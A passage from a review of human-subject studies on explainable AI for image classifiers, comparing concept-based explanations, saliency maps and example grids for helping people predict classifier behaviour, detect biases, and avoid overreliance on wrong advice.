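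Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of people who had explanations by the accuracy of those who had none:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations}}{\text{accuracy without explanations}}$$

Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on CRAFT. It scored 94.5/61.6 = 1.53 for the biased classifier of huskies and wolves, the best result of any method. CRAFT also improved people's predictions in a task with two plant families whose leaves are hard to tell apart by shape, but its lead over saliency maps was much smaller there. People averaged 86.1% with CRAFT, 85.0% with SmoothGrad, a saliency method, 78.6% with ACE, and 75.2% without explanations.

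Neither maps nor concepts helped in the task with two species of fox. Maps had helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which led Colin and colleagues to suggest that people may have needed to know *what* in these regions mattered. CRAFT is meant to show this, but crops of two similar foxes may be as hard to tell apart as the foxes themselves. A label such as "large ears" might work better, but the test did not include named concepts.

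Colin and colleagues also found that a common measure of faithfulness, based on deleting the most important pixels, poorly predicted which maps would help people. Researchers use similar measures to compare concept methods, including ConEx and LAD, so a method that scores better may not give more useful explanations.

Ramaswamy and colleagues examined how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 workers on Mechanical Turk, divided them into four groups, and showed each worker ten photographs of scenes. For each photograph, workers in three of the groups went through a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked those they could see. A program used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four possible classes, and the workers then chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

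| Explanation | Visible concepts that workers ticked | Median time per image | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Workers given 8 concepts were 4.8 percentage points more accurate than workers given examples. Assuming about 31 people per group, individual results varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

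The figures for concepts are based on the class that scored highest given the concepts workers ticked, not on the workers' own guesses. The researchers also used only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the classifier's prediction, so someone who recognized every concept would have scored 100%. All the errors came from concepts that people overlooked or ticked by mistake. With a less accurate explanation, even perfect recognition would not have been enough to score 100%.

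The workers then chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing how often each matched the classifier's prediction. Only 6% chose 64 concepts, while 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. Most bottleneck models for CUB use 112 concepts, and SECA's pedestrian table has 78 before counting combinations. A developer can shorten SECA's list by showing only the concepts with the highest values of V. Merging detailed concepts into broader ones would also help, but only up to a point, because Mishra and Rzeszotarski's experiments supported a balance between coarse and fine explanations.

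### Finding a fault without a hint

Developers and auditors need explanations mainly to find faults. In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, workers with saliency maps were right 52% of the time, which suggests that the maps do little to help people find faults. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether automatically discovered concepts help more.

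The researchers invented two animals made of eight blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the colour and shape of the blocks were also related to the class. To find out which properties the trained network used, the researchers changed one at a time. Moving the legs changed 41.7% of its predictions, changing the colour 7.1%, and changing the shape 3.9%. The 240 participants then had to say which properties were relevant to the network.

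One group saw only a grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other. This group identified the relevant properties better than the group that saw concepts. A third group saw images that the researchers had gradually altered to change the prediction, and did about as well as the grid group.

The study was a hard test for concept explanations because its five concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34), and the researchers did not indicate which animal each one was associated with. Image patches also don't show well where the legs are relative to the rest of the body. SECA's table links each named concept to a class, so it might do better. But a method that needs 42 hours of paid labelling should have to outperform a grid of sorted images, which costs almost nothing.

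In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues also found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking people whether they approve of a classifier therefore does not show whether they understand it.

People may also see a fault in an explanation without realizing it is a fault. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that decided whether a person near a railway was in danger. For each decision, participants saw five other images that the AI supposedly treated as similar. Images that all showed someone equally close to the tracks suggested that the AI used distance, while images that all had the same background suggested that it used the background, which had nothing to do with the danger.

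Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 60.1 when the images matched in distance and 48.5 when they did not, so they noticed differences in distance and cared about them. For the background, the ratings were 55.0 and 53.6, which is not a significant difference. Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones, even though an instruction video had warned them that the AI might fail in other situations if the images were too similar. The ratings don't show whether people overlooked the repeated background or thought it harmless, but an auditor would miss the fault in either case.

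*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) found a related problem in an earlier experiment with 33 people. Participants rated the AI about equally low whether a set of images showed various actions on the tracks or the same wrong action every time. They rated it higher when every image showed exactly the action in the original. Yet the varied sets suggest that the AI has learned the general idea of being on the tracks, which is desirable. The coherence that makes concepts easy to recognize in matching games may therefore also make a narrow or biased classifier look good.

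In both experiments, the researchers assembled the image sets by hand, without a real AI. This gave them control over what each set showed, but a real method would produce messier sets. A written concept such as "gravel background" might also be harder to overlook than a background repeated across images.

### When an explanation makes an error convincing

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a large study in which clinicians received AI advice about medical images. Explanations written in sentences led to severe overreliance, meaning that clinicians followed wrong advice too readily. Written explanations could help when clinicians also had a saliency map. Explanations were most useful when correct advice came with a correct explanation and incorrect advice with an incorrect one.

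These were ordinary sentences rather than lists of concepts, but the same thing could happen with "The classifier predicted 'ambulance' because of the flashing light and the stripe." A reader will probably look for a light and a stripe in the photograph and find both. That seems to confirm the explanation, but it shows only that the two things are present, not that the classifier used them. The sentence is also easy to believe because it gives the reason a person would give, and it leaves out anything that might raise doubts, such as a blurred saliency map or a V of only 0.21.

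Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. A person who always agrees with it scores 80%, and so does a person who catches 10 of its 20 errors but wrongly rejects 10 of its correct predictions. Researchers can tell the two apart only by reporting results separately for the classifier's right and wrong predictions.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) studied this with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* Some judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the others told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model got two of them wrong. Each model used six concepts, and all six were clearly visible in every bird photograph.

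| Support from the model | Accuracy with emails | Accuracy with birds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| prediction | 81% | 79% |
| prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| prediction and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of support were not statistically significant, so on average, showing concepts helped little more than showing the prediction alone. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Those who did in the bird task reached 86%, significantly more than people who saw only the prediction. They may have been more motivated, although leaving out people who never changed concepts made no such difference in the email task. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) also found some evidence that changing concepts helps, especially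 with less accurate models. However, its study of laypeople used a blackjack task and had only 13 participants per group.

Concepts apparently helped people notice the model's errors in the email task, but not in the bird task. People who saw concepts correctly judged 68% of the emails that the model misjudged, compared with 55% for those who saw only its prediction. In the bird task, the averages imply that people without support correctly judged roughly 70% of the birds that the model misjudged. This fell to about 55% with the prediction alone and to about 50% with concepts that they could not change. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from the prediction, and the concepts did not reduce it. But each person saw only two such birds, and the differences were not statistically significant.

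None of these studies compared accurate explanations with inaccurate ones. To test whether an inaccurate explanation can persuade people, researchers need a classifier whose behaviour they know, for example because they planted a bias and confirmed that the classifier relies on it. Some participants should get an accurate explanation, and others an equally fluent one naming concepts that are visible in the image but that the classifier doesn't use. If both groups trust the classifier equally and predict its output equally well, the participants responded to the wording and learned nothing about the classifier. The test also needs a group without explanations, and no participant should get a hint about the fault, because TCAV helped Adebayo and colleagues' participants only when they had a hint.

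SECA's pedestrian classifiers would suit such a test. One group could read the table for the classifier that responds to time stamps, another could read a table that lists hair and clothing instead, and a third could look at photographs sorted by the classifier's score. All three groups would then predict the classifier's output for new photographs, including women with a time stamp and men without one. Only people who understood that the classifier relies on the stamp would expect it to classify the women as men.
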